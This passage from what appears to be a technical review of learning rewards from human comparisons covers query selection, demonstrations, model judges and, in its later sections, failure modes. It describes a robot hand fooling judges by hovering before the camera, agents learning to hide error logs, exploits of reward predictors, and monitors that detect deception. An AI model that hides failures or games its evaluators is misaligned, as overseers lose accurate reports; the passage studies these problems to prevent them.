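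For a robot, the proportion of informative pairs probably depends on the task. When almost any pair of clips shows one robot moving faster than the other, random queries are enough to train the predictor. On the Quadruped, and in tasks where an arm must first reach an object, many pairs may show two uninformative failures. *PEBBLE* and *B-Pref* also drew candidates from a store of the agent's past behaviour, including a phase of deliberate exploration, so the selection rules were applied to more varied clips.

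The benefit of active selection varies, and so does the importance of the extra computing time it takes. In Oh's experiments, a cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. This difference matters a lot when another model supplies the answers almost for free. But if a person needs five minutes to compare two texts, the extra 172 seconds per cycle are less than the time it takes to answer one question.

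Faster uncertainty estimates, such as Zhou and Biyik's filter from September 2026, can avoid some of this computation. But Zhou and Biyik tested the filter only on recorded behaviour, so we can't conclude from its speed that choosing which pairs to ask about helps an agent whose behaviour keeps changing.

### When selection is worth trying

Selecting which pairs to ask about makes the most sense when each answer is expensive. At 2017 prices, saving a third of the comparisons in an Atari run would be worth about $12, so a selection rule that doubled the $25 computing bill would lose money. If the judges were highly paid specialists, saving a third of the comparisons could easily cover the extra computing.

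The task should also be one that random queries don't already solve within the budget, which a small pilot can check. If an agent trained on 300 random comparisons does almost as well as one trained on 600, collecting fewer comparisons is simpler than using a rule to select them. A selection rule could save more labels when the agent improves slowly and most random pairs are uninformative.

The judges need to be fairly consistent on the pairs that the rule selects, not just on average. Asking about some of these pairs twice, or asking a second judge, would reveal whether the rule is selecting pairs that the predictor hasn't yet learned to rank or pairs that have no stable answer. Pilots with a synthetic judge can't settle this, because a program answers close calls as consistently as easy ones.

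The ensemble's disagreement also has to predict its error, which a team can test before relying on it. Gleave and Irving's check works for any project with a few thousand comparisons. The team trains one model on all of them, treats its predictions as correct, and measures whether an ensemble trained on a smaller share disagrees most where it is most wrong. A weak correlation is a reason to improve the ensemble or keep choosing queries at random. A strong correlation is only moderately reassuring, because the first model learned from the same data and may make the same mistakes as the ensemble.

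Choosing pairs by predictor disagreement is reasonable to try on a new control task with small networks trained from scratch, given the results on the Quadruped and the harder arm tasks. For a reward model built on a pretrained language model, the evidence favours random pairs or pairs with a large expected gap in quality over the most uncertain pairs. In either case, it is sensible to keep choosing some pairs at random, because they help measure what selection adds and can reveal mistakes that all the predictors share.

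## Other ways to need fewer human comparisons

Besides choosing better questions, a team can reduce the number of human comparisons it needs in several ways. The agent can start from an expert's example or explore before anyone judges its behavior. The reward predictor can learn from clips that nobody has judged, and a pretrained model can compare clips in a person's place. A team can combine most of these methods with each other and with selective questioning.

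### Starting from expert demonstrations

Comparisons convey little if the agent never does anything worth comparing, as in Montezuma's Revenge, where most pairs of an untrained agent's clips are ties. Ibarz and colleagues therefore trained their agents on recordings of an expert game tester before collecting any comparisons. Training had four stages:

1. The agent imitates the recordings. The algorithm raises its estimated value for each of the expert's actions until it exceeds the estimates for all other actions by a fixed margin.
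2. The agent plays, and the judge compares up to 500 pairs of clips from this play.
3. The reward predictor learns from the answers, and the agent trains on the recordings again, now with predicted rewards.
4. The usual loop begins. The recordings stay in the replay buffer, and the algorithm keeps favouring the expert's actions.

The group tested this on nine Atari games with budgets of 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 and 6,800 comparisons. By their estimate, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, though most of these runs used the synthetic judge. The demonstrations contain 12 to 84 minutes of play per game, while answering 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons outperformed agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode,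 improved results significantly.

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without recordings of expert play made no progress, no matter how many comparisons they received. With recordings, they could learn from comparisons. The best set-up for these games also labelled some comparisons automatically, by pairing each clip from the agent's first play with a random clip from the recordings and marking the expert's clip as the winner. The first 500 queries contain 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 comparisons without asking anyone. Agents trained this way averaged 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye, below the expert's averages of 33,220 and 72,415.

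The automatic labels helped in Private Eye, where, without them, adding comparisons to the recordings made the agent much worse than imitation alone. But the labels are correct only if the expert always plays better than the agent. In Breakout, the expert never tunnelled behind the wall of blocks, and the labels lowered the agent's score.

Demonstrations from a weak expert can also do harm without automatic labels. In Enduro, agents trained on comparisons alone far outscored the expert, and adding demonstrations lowered the agents' scores because the algorithm kept favouring the expert's actions. When Ibarz's group gradually removed this bias, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Anyone using demonstrations therefore needs to know roughly how good the expert is.

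### Varied behaviour before the first question

An untrained robot mostly twitches on the floor, and a judge has little basis for preferring one twitch to another. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues let the robot explore for 10,000 steps, about ten episodes, before asking anything. During this phase the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s is the current state, written as a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour in the replay buffer. The reward is −2.3 if that neighbour is 0.1 away and 0.7 if it is 2 away. An agent that maximises this reward spreads its visits over as many different states as it can, so the first clips differ enough to compare.

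The number of comparisons still depended heavily on the task. The last column shows how long answering them would take at the 2017 pace of three to five seconds each.

| Tasks | Comparisons tested | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | 400 to 1,400 | 20 minutes to 2 hours |
| Robot arm: closing a drawer, opening a window or door, pressing a button | 2,500 to 10,000 | 2 to 14 hours |
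| Robot arm: sweeping an object into a hole, opening a drawer | 25,000 to 50,000 | 21 to 69 hours |

On the walking and running tasks, PEBBLE needed only 1,400 comparisons to match training on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method, even with 2,100 comparisons, did worse than it did when trained on the true reward.

Part of that advantage comes from relabelling stored experience. Lee's group added exploration separately on the Quadruped to isolate its effect, and it sped up learning and improved the final result. Exploration also helped the updated 2017 method on the Quadruped and Walker. These results are learning curves at fixed budgets, so they don't show how many comparisons exploration saves.

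The authors also judged clips themselves and taught a Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, while the 2017 team had used 900. However, the learning algorithm had also changed, and the evidence is again a video.

Exploration needs no expert and little computing, but the distance formula doesn't take the task into account. An arm waving through empty space in a new way scores as high as an arm that moves the drawer, which may be one reason the arm tasks needed so many answers.

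### Learning more from each answer

Semi-supervised learning trains the reward predictor on unjudged clips as well as on the human comparisons. SURF (Park et al., 2022) uses the predictor's predictions for unjudged pairs as extra labels, a technique called pseudo-labelling. It also trains on altered copies of the judged clips.

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) train a network to convert each state and action into an internal representation and use it to predict the representation of the next state. This needs no human answers, so the network can train on every step the agent has taken, including those no one has judged. A final layer, fitted to the comparisons, turns the representation into a reward. Actions with similar consequences should end up with similar representations, so an answer about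 one also informs the reward for the others.

The researchers added both methods to PEBBLE and ran each ten times with a perfect synthetic judge. The scores below are averaged over training and scaled so that an agent trained on the true reward would score 1.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | With SURF | With next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
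| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Both methods help most when answers are scarce. Metcalf's group claims that 50 comparisons with next-state prediction achieve what 500 achieve without it, but the table doesn't support this for Walker (0.62 with 50, against 0.74 with 500) or Cheetah (0.70 against 0.86). An earlier version, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), also tested 100 comparisons. With next-state prediction, the score on Walker was then 0.78, so the method needs about a fifth as many comparisons on that task.

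The tenfold claim does hold on the Quadruped, where a second variant of next-state prediction scored 0.65 with 50 comparisons and plain PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500. For the variant in the table, the 2022 paper reports a Quadruped score of 0.83 with 50 comparisons, but the 2024 paper reports 0.31. The 2024 paper lists 0.83 under a rival method, so someone probably swapped two columns.

SURF lowered performance on Cheetah with 500 comparisons. One possible reason is that SURF trains on its own guesses, so wrong ones reinforce themselves. Averaged over four kinds of synthetic judge, including some that made mistakes, SURF scored 0.54, plain PEBBLE 0.53, and next-state prediction 0.68. These results come from the paper that proposed next-state prediction, though it kept SURF's published settings.

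Next-state prediction takes extra computing and can fail. In the arm tasks, where successive observations look nearly the same, the second variant often learned to give every state the same representation. In Atari, Ibarz's group tried another semi-supervised technique in 2018, but it helped little and made training less stable. They suspected this was because the reward in these games can change abruptly between screens that look almost alike.

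Another option is to pretrain the reward predictor. Ibarz's group reused layers from a network trained to recognise photographs, which saved a few comparisons in some games. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained the predictor itself on other tasks, so it needed only a few comparisons to adapt to a new one. This requires related tasks with known answers. A lab with many similar robot-arm tasks may have them, but someone teaching a single unusual behaviour won't.

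### Letting a model compare the clips

A vision-language model, trained on images and text from many sources, can sometimes evaluate behaviour from a written description of the goal. In the simplest approach, the reward is the similarity between the model's numerical representations of an image and of the description. *Preference VLM* (2025) shows that this reward only roughly follows an expert's progress through a robot-arm task, and concludes that such models need fine-tuning with human feedback.

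Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, ask the model for comparisons instead. The system picks two random images from the agent's experience and prompts the model to describe how well each achieves the goal. A second prompt asks it to choose the better image based on these descriptions. If the model finds no difference, the system drops the pair. The system uses the remaining answers to train a reward predictor in the PEBBLE loop. For a new task, a person writes one sentence, such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole".

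The group tested seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and folding a cloth. On six of them, the agents did at least as well as agents trained on comparisons from the true reward. They did worse on folding the cloth, even though the group switched to a stronger model for that task. Asking the same model to score single images from 0 to 1 worked worse on every task. On the drawer task, it gave nearly every image a zero, so the predictor learned to output zero everywhere.

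These results depend on some help from the researchers, who made the robot invisible in the three arm tasks to focus the model on the object. Hiding the robot is easy in a simulator but harder with a real camera. The model was also given still images rather than clips. A still image of an upside-down Hopper doesn't show which way it is rotating, so this version couldn't be used to teach a backflip.

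The model's answers were more accurate when the two images showed very different amounts of progress. *PRIMT* likewise found that the vision-language model agreed with human experts more often when the clips were easier to tell apart by eye. This is a problem for selective questioning if the predictors tend to disagree about clips that look alike, because the model is least reliable on those pairs.

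*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) leaves out the reward predictor and trains the policy directly on a vision-language model's comparisons. RL-VLM-F generally did worse than this method when both used the same fixed set of comparisons. But RL-VLM-F was designed to collect new comparisons as the agent learns, so a fixed set puts it at a disadvantage.

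### How often models agree with people

*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, September 2026) gives the most direct figures on agreement between models and people. Eight open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters compared pairs of videos of robot arms and hands. Each model described the two videos in words and then chose between the descriptions. Three people judged 200 of the same pairs, and their majority vote served as the standard.

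On a standard set of simulated tasks, the models agreed with the majority on 78 to 87 percent of pairs, averaging 83 percent. In a simulation matched to a real robot, they agreed on 88.5 to 93 percent. Larger models weren't consistently better.

The higher figures are probably due in part to easy pairs. The videos in the matched simulation came from six policies, three that succeeded more than half the time and three that succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. Late in a training run, both clips come from the same agent and may differ only slightly, so a model could agree with people less often. *R2S-Eval* also used the answers only to rank finished policies. Errors matter less in ranking than in training, where an agent can learn behaviour that the judge overrates.

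When the researchers swapped the order of the two videos, the models picked the same winner 91.5 percent of the time. In close cases, they tended to favour whichever video came first. Random ordering cancels this bias over the thousands of comparisons needed to rank policies. In reward learning, where the system usually asks about each pair only once, the bias adds noise to the answers. A team could ask about each pair in both orders and discard pairs with contradictory answers, but this would take twice as much computation.

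If we count every disagreement with the majority as an error, a model that disagrees 17 percent of the time gives at most about 0.34 bits of information per answer, compared with 0.60 bits for a person who is wrong 8 percent of the time. A team can make up for this by asking the model more questions, because its answers are cheap. But extra questions don't correct a mistake the model makes consistently, such as misreading a certain kind of movement.

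### General reward models for robots

A team can also skip task-specific comparisons and use a reward model trained in advance on many robots. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on about a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, plus some of people. The model takes a video and a written instruction and estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame.

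The researchers needed comparisons to train it but collected no new human answers. They constructed the comparisons in three ways:

- A successful attempt beats a failed attempt at the same task, and an attempt that got further beats one that got less far.
- A video that matches the instruction beats a video of a different task.
- A video playing forwards beats a version that runs partly in reverse, which imitates a robot undoing its own work.

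Training on comparisons made the model much better at ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts. The researchers tested it on new recordings from three universities, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.31 when trained only on estimates of progress. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means the model put 82 percent of pairs in the right order. The best earlier reward model scored 0.50.

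Liang's group also tried the 2017 approach of scoring each video separately and comparing the totals, but this reached only 0.33. In the version that reached 0.64, the network takes both videos as input together and predicts the winner.

In a test on a real robot arm, a pretrained policy that succeeded 20 percent of the time reached 85 percent after at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards. With the earlier model's rewards, it reached 55 percent. That model often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the error. A person still had to put the objects back between attempts, but nobody compared any clips. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

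Robometer is also a useful starting point for training on new data. Fine-tuning it on 11,000 recordings of robot successes and failures raised its ranking score on that data from 0.44 to about 0.80, while the same fine-tuning of the underlying vision-language model gave at most 0.10. This supports the idea of pretraining on other tasks, although the experiment didn't measure how many human comparisons that would save. Training Robometer took about two days on four high-end graphics processors, but other teams don't have to repeat that training because the model is public.

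A team that relies on these models instead of human comparisons loses the ability to teach a preference that nobody has put into words. Robometer rewards progress on a stated task, and for successful recordings it assumes that progress rises steadily from start to finish. It has no direct way to learn that one person prefers a slower, gentler handover. The models in *R2S-Eval* preferred a smooth grasp to one that needed a second try, so model judges can take some account of style. But they apply their own standard unless the prompt states another.

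Human comparisons are still useful for checking whether that standard is right. People in Lyu's experiment needed 12 seconds per pair to compare full videos of a robot arm. At that rate, one person can judge 200 pairs in 40 minutes, enough to estimate a model's agreement rate to within about 5 percentage points before the team relies on the model for thousands of answers.

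## Where judgements mislead, and how to test the learned reward

Human comparisons are a good standard only if people can see what the agent did and pick the clip showing the behaviour they want more of. If either condition fails, the reward predictor fits the mistaken answers along with the rest, and the agent learns the behaviour that people wrongly preferred.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

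OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 work describes a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping.

A single camera shows little about distance along its line of sight, so a hand hovering in front of an object can look much like a hand grasping it. Hovering is presumably also easier to learn than grasping, since the fingers don't have to close on anything. Once the judges had preferred a few clips of hovering, the predictor gave hovering a high reward and the agent did more of it, without needing any intention to fool them.

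The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. This worked because somebody had noticed the agent's trick and knew what information was missing. The lines don't show how firmly the fingers grip, or whether the object would slip when the hand lifts it. Each would need its own cue, and the team would have to think of it in advance or catch the agent exploiting its absence.

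More comparisons don't help, because the judges make the same mistake each time and every predictor in the ensemble learns it. Online feedback doesn't help either, because it works only if the judges recognise bad behaviour, and these judges thought they were seeing a grasp.

### Judges who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this situation mathematically. They assume that the judge sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares clips by the total reward she expects under that belief. For each clip, she therefore judges

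G_obs = Σ B(what happened, given what she saw) × G(what happened)

where G is the true total reward, B is the probability she gives to each possible course of events, and the sum runs over all of them. If the same events always look the same to the judge, even infinitely many comparisons lead to a policy that maximises the average of G_obs. The agent then learns to behave in a way that looks good to the judge, which may differ from behaving well.

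In the main example, an agent installs software while the judge reads only the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1. The agent can then try to install a second package, which is worth 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. It can also suppress the error messages, which makes a failure worth −6 because the judge would not want errors hidden. If the second installation fails with its errors suppressed, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver.

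Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time. When it doesn't appear in the log, the judge thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. Stopping has a true total of 1 and a hidden failure has 1 − 6 = −5, so she values such a log at the average, −2. She values a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises her estimate by 2 but lowers the true total by 1.

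| Policy | True average | Average as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install both, log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install both, hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better than the best one because it makes the judge overestimate it more. In this example, the judge can prevent it if she thinks a silent log has more than a five-sixths chance of hiding a failure. She then values silence at less than −4, and the agent no longer benefits from hiding errors.

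But a suspicious judge can cause a different failure. Suppose the second installation succeeds only 10 percent of the time, and the judge is 90 percent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, for a total reward of 1. But the judge estimates the total at −4.4 if the agent stops and −2.5 if it tries the second installation with full logging, which is also the true average for trying. The agent therefore keeps attempting an installation that usually fails. This is called overjustification, where the agent gives up real reward to correct the judge's underestimate of its performance. A robot hand might keep turning an object towards the camera to show its grip when it should be putting the object away.

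Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks best to the judge but isn't, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that she underrates.

Their judge is in some respects better than a real one, because she calculates expected values and makes only the errors the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If she also knew exactly how often this agent hides errors, and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average. A person comparing two-second clips of a policy that changes every few minutes doesn't know exactly how often it hides errors.

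A possible remedy is to include the judge's beliefs in the formula that explains her answers. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a synthetic judge whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. The standard method chose a wrong policy in all four, and the corrected method chose the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the answers can't determine the reward for each case separately. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the answers left the reward undetermined there too.

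Nobody knows a judge's beliefs about every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of a few features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If the judge approves of a clip because she believes it shows a grasp, the algorithm should credit grasping rather than hovering. They prove that this recovers the judge's values if her beliefs across clips vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. Since nobody can list the judge's own features, they also suggest using the internal representations of large pretrained models instead.

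This work is theoretical and includes no experiments. Applying it to the robot hand would also require knowing that the judge had misread the clip. Her answer wouldn't show this, because a judge who wrongly thinks she saw a grasp gives the same answer as one who saw a real grasp. The white lines are a cruder solution, but they correct the judge's mistaken belief.

### What people reward by mistake

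People can also see everything in a clip and still reward the wrong part of it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of deadly traps to find keys and treasure. The game doesn't subtract points for deaths, but the human judges in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments marked them as bad, and the agent became passive.

The agent is more likely to learn to stand still when rewards are rare. Suppose one clip in ten shows the character dying and one in fifty shows it collecting a reward. In a random pair of clips, the chance that exactly one shows a death is 18 percent, while the chance that exactly one shows a reward is only about 4 percent. The agent therefore learns mostly from comparisons that favor avoiding death, which it can do by standing still.

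The judges may only have been following instructions. Ibarz's group based its instructions on those from 2017, which told contractors that a clip showing a death was "definitely bad". This advice makes sense in BeamRider, where the ship constantly meets enemies and must shoot them to survive, but in Montezuma's Revenge it leaves out the reason for taking risks.

The briefing may also have contributed to the trouble in Breakout, where the judge valued hitting the ball above scoring. The 2017 guide to Breakout mentions hitting the ball before it mentions breaking the blocks. The briefing can't explain the same mistake in Pong, because the Pong guide's only criterion is whether balls get past a paddle.

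Attempts to encourage exploration caused a different problem. Ibarz and colleagues examined the human answers and found that the judge preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of making it explore.

They don't trace the mechanism in detail, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose the predictor learns to give 1 for a clip in which the character approaches a door and −0.3 for one in which it walks away. An agent that walks back and forth earns 0.7 for each round trip and never has to open the door. Potential shaping avoids this by subtracting the same amount when the agent retreats as it added when the agent approached, so a round trip earns nothing. For the learned reward to do the same, a judge would have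 to dislike retreating exactly as much as she likes approaching, and nothing in the comparison process ensures that she does.

Shaping by people has also worked well in the Ant task, where judges preferred robots that stood upright, and in Enduro, where they rewarded progress towards passing a car. Ibarz and colleagues suspect that shaping also explains why human answers did better than synthetic ones in BeamRider.

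In the first two cases, the agent had little to gain from repeating the intermediate step. For the Ant, if both robots were upright, the contractors had to choose the faster one, so an upright robot could improve only by running. In Enduro, a car that keeps closing the gap eventually overtakes, and the instructions also counted being passed as bad. However, an agent can hit a ball or approach a door indefinitely without getting closer to the goal. Before asking people to reward an intermediate step, a team should therefore check whether the agent could repeat that step forever or do it instead of the task.

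### What happens after the clip ends

An Atari clip lasts 25 steps, but the agent's decisions depend on a much longer period. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after the first 25 steps make up 0.99²⁵, or 78 percent, of the total weight in the agent's calculation. For the robots, with a discount factor of 0.995, the share ranges from 93 percent for 15-step clips to 74 percent for 60-step clips.

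An agent can still learn a long task from judgements of short clips, because the judge doesn't have to see an action and its consequence together. If one clip shows a submarine running out of air and the judge marks it as bad, the predictor can learn to penalise that event. Reinforcement learning can then train the agent to surface earlier. This works as long as the consequence is visible in some clip and the predictor gives it about the right weight. In Seaquest, the predictor gave running out of air the wrong weight, and the agents never learned to surface.

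Some consequences don't show up clearly in any single clip. Suppose a walking robot drifts sideways by one centimetre per clip. A judge comparing it with a robot that walks straight will probably call the clips a tie, and the predictor will learn not to penalise drifting. After 40 clips' worth of walking, the robot is 40 centimetres off course.

Short clips also hide repetition from judges. In a clip from the endless Pong rallies of 2017, the play looks equally competent whether the rally has lasted two seconds or ten minutes. Even if a judge knew that the rally had gone on too long, the Atari predictor couldn't learn this from her, since it receives only four consecutive frames. Christiano and colleagues mention that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, could make the reward depend on the whole sequence of observations. Judges would then also need to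 see enough of the sequence to judge it.

If the regret model is right, people also count how promising or dangerous the final position is, even though the contractors in 2017 were briefed to judge only the events in the clip. Their judgements could then convey useful information about the future, but only if they correctly predict what the agent will do next. A judge who wrongly assumes that a car heading for a wall will brake may prefer that clip.

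### Random errors in the answers

Misread clips and misdirected shaping bias the predictor consistently in one direction. Slips of the finger or attention cause errors in both directions, so more comparisons can average them out. This is probably why the 5 to 10 percent error rates Ibarz and colleagues observed did little harm in most games.

Montezuma's Revenge was the exception, perhaps because so many of its comparisons were ties. The same error rate does much more damage when rewards are rare. Suppose a judge errs on 10 percent of 6,800 comparisons, naming a random winner when the right answer is a tie. If only 2 percent of the pairs have a real winner, the predictor receives about 122 correct winners and 680 false ones. If 70 percent do, as might happen in a shooting game, it still receives about 680 false winners, but about 4,300 correct ones.

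The simulated judges in *B-Pref* let researchers study one kind of imperfection at a time. Lee and colleagues started with a judge that always picks the clip with the higher total true reward, then changed one thing about it in each variant.

| Judge | How it answers | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs | Often poor results |
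| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer to 10 percent of pairs | Often poor results |
| Short-sighted | Counts each step 10 percent less than the one after it | No conclusion drawn |
| Skipping | Drops pairs in which both clips earn little | Good results, better than with perfect answers on the Quadruped |
| Tying | Answers "tie" when the totals are nearly equal | Good results, better than with perfect answers on the Quadruped |

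Wrong answers did the damage, and withheld answers didn't. This supports the 2017 decision to offer "tie" and "can't tell" as options.

The short-sighted judge represents someone who mainly remembers how a clip ended. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps carry more than half of the weight in its judgement. Lee and colleagues plotted the results for this judge but didn't discuss them, so readers of the benchmark get no clear warning about people who judge by endings.

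A 10 percent error rate did more harm in these tests than in most of the Atari games. The Atari agents also had expert demonstrations to learn from, and their predictor used the 2017 correction for random answers, which limits the harm from any single wrong answer.

Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce that protection with label smoothing, which changes the recorded answer from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. It barely helped in their test, which used the Walker, 500 comparisons and the mistaken judge. They present label smoothing as following the earlier papers, but the 2017 correction adjusts the prediction instead of the answer. If the judge contradicts the predictor at a gap of 10, the loss is 3.0 with the 2017 correction and 9.5 with label smoothing. A single mistake can therefore still have a large effect under label smoothing, so the weak result is little evidence about the original correction.

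### Testing predictions on held-out comparisons

The easiest test of a reward predictor is to see how well it predicts comparisons that it wasn't trained on. The 2017 system already sets some comparisons aside, so this test needs no extra human time. Low accuracy on them means that the predictor is overfitting, that it can't represent the task, or that the judge's answers are inconsistent. Checking whether the judge answers repeated pairs the same way helps to distinguish these causes.

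High accuracy is much less informative. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, the predictors for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fitted the answers closely, yet new agents exploited the frozen versions of both. The Enduro predictor had the worst fit, but its agent played well. These results are for training comparisons, but held-out comparisons from the same clips would have the same weakness.

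Averaging over held-out clips can hide a rare but large error. Suppose an exploit appears in one clip per thousand, the predictor overrates it by 20 points, and every other prediction is perfect. The average error is only 0.02 points per clip. About 0.2 percent of pairs contain the exploit, so it can lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points, and a held-out set of 260 comparisons has a 59 percent chance of containing no such pair. But an agent that learns to use only the exploit receives 20 undeserved points per clip, and it will choose to do so if good behaviour earns 10.

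A general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let ε be the predictor's average error per clip on the data. Let C be the largest factor by which a policy makes any type of clip more common than it was in the data, which is 1,000 in the example. For an agent that maximises the predicted reward,

true reward lost per clip ≤ (C for the agent's policy + C for the best policy) × ε

A small ε therefore guarantees a good policy only if both values of C are modest. Reinforcement learning tends to increase C, because it makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. For behaviour that never appeared in the data, C is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

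*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives an example from a small grid world with a goal block. The researchers fitted a reward function directly to the true reward, so no human error was involved. The learned reward closely matched the true reward in the training environment, but its predictions changed substantially when they added a second goal block. The resulting policy was still good, which they attributed to luck. In another variation, with an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, and the agent would earn no true reward.

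Held-out comparisons come from the same judge as the training comparisons and use the same kind of clip, so a predictor that rewards hovering in the grasping task could score perfectly on them.

### Comparing learned and true reward over time

When a true reward exists, as in a benchmark or a simulator, a team can compare the learned reward with it. Ibarz and colleagues divided play into stretches of equal length and plotted each stretch's total predicted reward against its total true reward. The level and scale of a learned reward are arbitrary, so the two rewards match perfectly if the points fall on any rising straight line.

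They did this for stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps (67 seconds of play). The short stretches show whether the predictor rewards the right moment, and the long ones show whether it ranks whole periods of play correctly. A predictor that matches over 1,000 steps but not over 25 may be rewarding the right goal at the wrong time, the flaw that probably made some of the frozen predictors exploitable. With human answers, the match failed in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the same three games in which agents trained on human answers did clearly worse than agents trained on synthetic ones.

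The plots used play from the finished agent, and in the synthetic case from the most successful run. They therefore covered the behaviour the predictor had learned most about and left out exploits that a different agent might find. In Lee and colleagues' plots, the learned and true rewards look reasonably well aligned, but these plots also use behaviour from the trained policy. Adding clips from early agents, failed runs and deliberately bad policies would make the test harder.

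The comparison is impossible for the tasks that most need the method, because they have no true reward. A team can still run it on a related benchmark with the same judges and instructions. That would reveal a habit among the judges, such as valuing hits over points, before the real task begins.

### Checking that behaviour improves with predicted reward

A clear warning sign during training is that the predicted reward rises while the behaviour gets worse, as happened in the Atari runs with frozen predictors. Without a true score, people have to judge whether the behaviour is getting worse.

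One way to test the learned reward is to save clips at regular intervals and later ask a judge to compare new clips with old ones, without saying which are which. The current predictor should score both sets, because earlier scores came from a different predictor with a different normalisation, and a rise in the logged reward may therefore mean nothing. At three to five seconds per answer, 100 pairs take five to eight minutes. If the predictor rates the new clips higher on average but the judge prefers them in only 35 of the 100 pairs, the disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

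A single bad result doesn't prove there is a lasting problem, because online feedback can correct an exploit once the judge has seen it. The test can also miss a decline that takes longer than a clip to show. If the behaviour fools the judge, the test will miss that too, because she will favour the behaviour more as the predicted reward rises, as she would have with the hovering hand.

### Watching whole episodes

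Some failures that are invisible in clips are obvious over a full episode. An observer would soon notice that a Pong rally never ends, that a submarine runs out of air every time, or that a character in Montezuma's Revenge hardly moves. She doesn't have to compare anything, so she can watch at several times normal speed and slow down when something looks odd. A sensible order is to start with the episodes with the highest predicted reward, where exploits should be concentrated, and then watch some random ones.

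Rare failures are hard to find by watching random episodes. If something goes wrong in one episode out of a hundred, a person who watches 20 has an 82 percent chance of missing it. She would need to watch about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Longer videos also don't add information that the camera didn't record.

### Asking a second judge with another view

To find out whether the first judge is being misled, a team needs information that she doesn't have. A second camera at the side of the robot hand would have shown the gap between the fingers and the object. In a simulator, a program could test for contact forces, or move the hand away and check whether the object follows. This is slower than comparing clips, but a team can do it for a small sample and look for cases where the extra information changes the judgement. Lang and colleagues mention a similar option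 for training itself, mixing a few judgements based on full information, which are harder to get, with many based on partial information.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, applied a version of this idea to small language-model agents. The ordinary reward depends mainly on the outcome, but a second model, the monitor, reads the agent's whole interaction and reports suspected deception. A separate verifier checks each report, and the agent loses reward for each one the verifier confirms. On a simulated shopping task, agents trained this way completed 39.8 percent more tasks without deception than the strongest alternative. The improvement persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the verifier's errors are small and the penalty outweighs whatever the agent gains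 by deceiving.

A second judge can't detect what neither view shows. If both judges received the same instructions, they may also misunderstand the task in the same way, for example by favouring hits in Breakout. Once the second judge's answers are used in training, the agent can learn behaviour that looks good from both angles. The team should therefore keep one view for testing only.

If other agents will train on the finished reward, the team should also freeze it and train a new agent with it from scratch, as McKinney and colleagues recommend. Someone still has to watch what the new agent does, preferably from the second camera.
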